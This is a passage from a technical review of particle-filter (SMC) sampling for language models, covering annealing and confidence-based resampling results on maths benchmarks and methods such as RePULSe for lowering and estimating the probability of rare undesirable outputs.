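On random sets of 128 problems, annealing raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 60.2% to 66.4%. It added at most three correct answers on the other benchmarks and with a 7-billion-parameter model, and none on GSM8K, the easiest set.

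The AIME tests covered two years and four Qwen models, which makes eight combinations. Giannone and colleagues averaged the accuracy over budgets of 2 to 32 particles, once with more weight on the large budgets and once with more weight on the small ones:

| Average | Combinations in which annealing beat the plain filter | Mean gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on large budgets | 8 of 8 | 3.9 |
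| More weight on small budgets | 4 of 8 | 0.3 |

These numbers don't support their conclusion that annealing helps most at small budgets, probably because two or four particles have little diversity to preserve. The filter with look-ahead beat the plain filter in 11 of the 12 averages reported for the two Qwen3 models, but it has to generate an extra step per particle at each resampling.

Annealing seems to help most with long solutions. With its reasoning mode off and up to 12,000 tokens per solution, Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.6% on AIME 2025 with the plain filter, 28.8% with best-of-N and 38.9% with annealing. With reasoning mode on and up to 32,000 tokens, it scored 35.5%. When solutions were limited to 4,000 tokens, annealing scored 18.9%, slightly below the plain filter's 20.0%. The plain filter also tended to end up with shorter answers.

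Flattening early scores can help even if sharper scores often help. Golowich and colleagues changed the sharpness of all the scores and then checked a random particle, so removing wrong solutions improved the result directly. Giannone and colleagues flattened only early scores and returned the solution with the highest final score, so one correct surviving particle could be enough. A filter that uses flatter scores early and sharper scores later might combine the advantages, but these experiments didn't test early and late sharpness separately.

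#### Filtering without a reward model

A filter can improve answers even without a reward. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) resampled partial solutions according to the model's own confidence. They favoured those with low recent entropy, where the model had put most of its probability on a few next tokens.

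One experiment used 16 particles with Qwen3-4B on the hardest quarter of each year's AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Compared with 16 independent samples, filtering raised the average share of correct solutions from 17.0% to 22.8% for 2024, from 4.9% to 8.3% for 2025 and from 5.6% to 14.7% for 2026. Each year's set contained only seven or eight problems, and results varied widely between the ten runs.

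The same filter, which uses confidence to steer generation, raised scores on HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical questions with expert grading criteria, by 8.7% relative to a single answer. Using confidence to pick the best of several finished answers instead lowered the score by 1.5%.

This filter has no reward, so its success can't come from accurately sampling a reward-tilted target. Giannone and colleagues call the weights heuristic. Apart from the 70-billion-parameter models that Loula and colleagues used, the base models in all these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gains may not carry over to much stronger systems.

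### When the distribution itself matters

Unlike a benchmark score, the penalised reward J depends on how a sampler spreads its probability among good outputs. A sampler that approximates the tilted distribution can approach the maximum of J without fine-tuning.

Suppose two kinds of reply earn the same reward and each has half of the target's probability. A sampler that writes only the first kind, and otherwise follows the target, has the same average reward as the target. But its KL divergence from the target is log 2, so its J is about 0.69β below the maximum. The mathematics tests above measured only accuracy, so we can't use them to judge how close a sampler comes to that maximum.

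Voting also needs an accurate distribution, but only over final answers. Feng and colleagues use SMC to estimate the total weight of each answer. It doesn't matter which solutions the sampler finds for a given answer, but losing most of the solutions that lead to one answer can change the result of the vote.

Someone looking for drug candidates wants many different molecules instead of one good one. In Loula and colleagues' molecule task, resampling improved both diversity and drug-likeness, even though it copies particles.

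#### Making bad outputs rarer

Coverage is especially important for finding undesirable outputs. Standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it during training, which happens less often as the model improves. If a failure occurs once in a million replies, a training run of 10,000 replies has a 1% chance of containing one, but a service that answers a billion queries would produce about a thousand.

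*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* describes RePULSe, a training method that searches for undesirable outputs. It defines a target by tilting the current model towards low rewards, for example with φ = exp(−r/β), and trains a second model to propose texts from that target. Importance sampling then corrects the proposals, without the resampling used in SMC. Training lowers the probability of the resulting texts, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning term maintains the average reward. Because the target changes with the model, the search keeps moving to the bad outputs that remain most likely.

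As in contrastive twist learning, the second model is trained to minimise the KL divergence from the target to its own distribution, so that it covers many kinds of bad output. This coverage matters because training may miss any kind of bad output that the second model never proposes, whereas one or a few good options may be enough when the goal is a helpful answer.

One experiment was small enough that the total probability of bad outputs could be calculated exactly. DistilGPT2, a small early language model, had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output counted as bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Standard methods quickly lowered the total probability of bad outputs and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. RePULSe also made half as many updates to the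 main model, because half of its samples came from the second model.

#### Estimating how likely bad outputs are

A developer may also want to know how likely a model is to produce a certain kind of bad output. If φ is 1 for those outputs and 0 for all others, this probability is the normalising constant Z. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) is a separate work on this problem.

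Plain sampling needs about 100 million samples to estimate a one-in-a-million probability with a relative standard error of 10%. SMC may need far fewer if its value function detects the early signs of a bad output, and its estimate Ẑ is unbiased even if the value function is poor.

However, good samples are not enough for this purpose, because Ẑ can vary enormously even when the samples are almost exact, as in the three-letter problem. If the sampler usually misses one kind of bad output, most runs will underestimate the risk.
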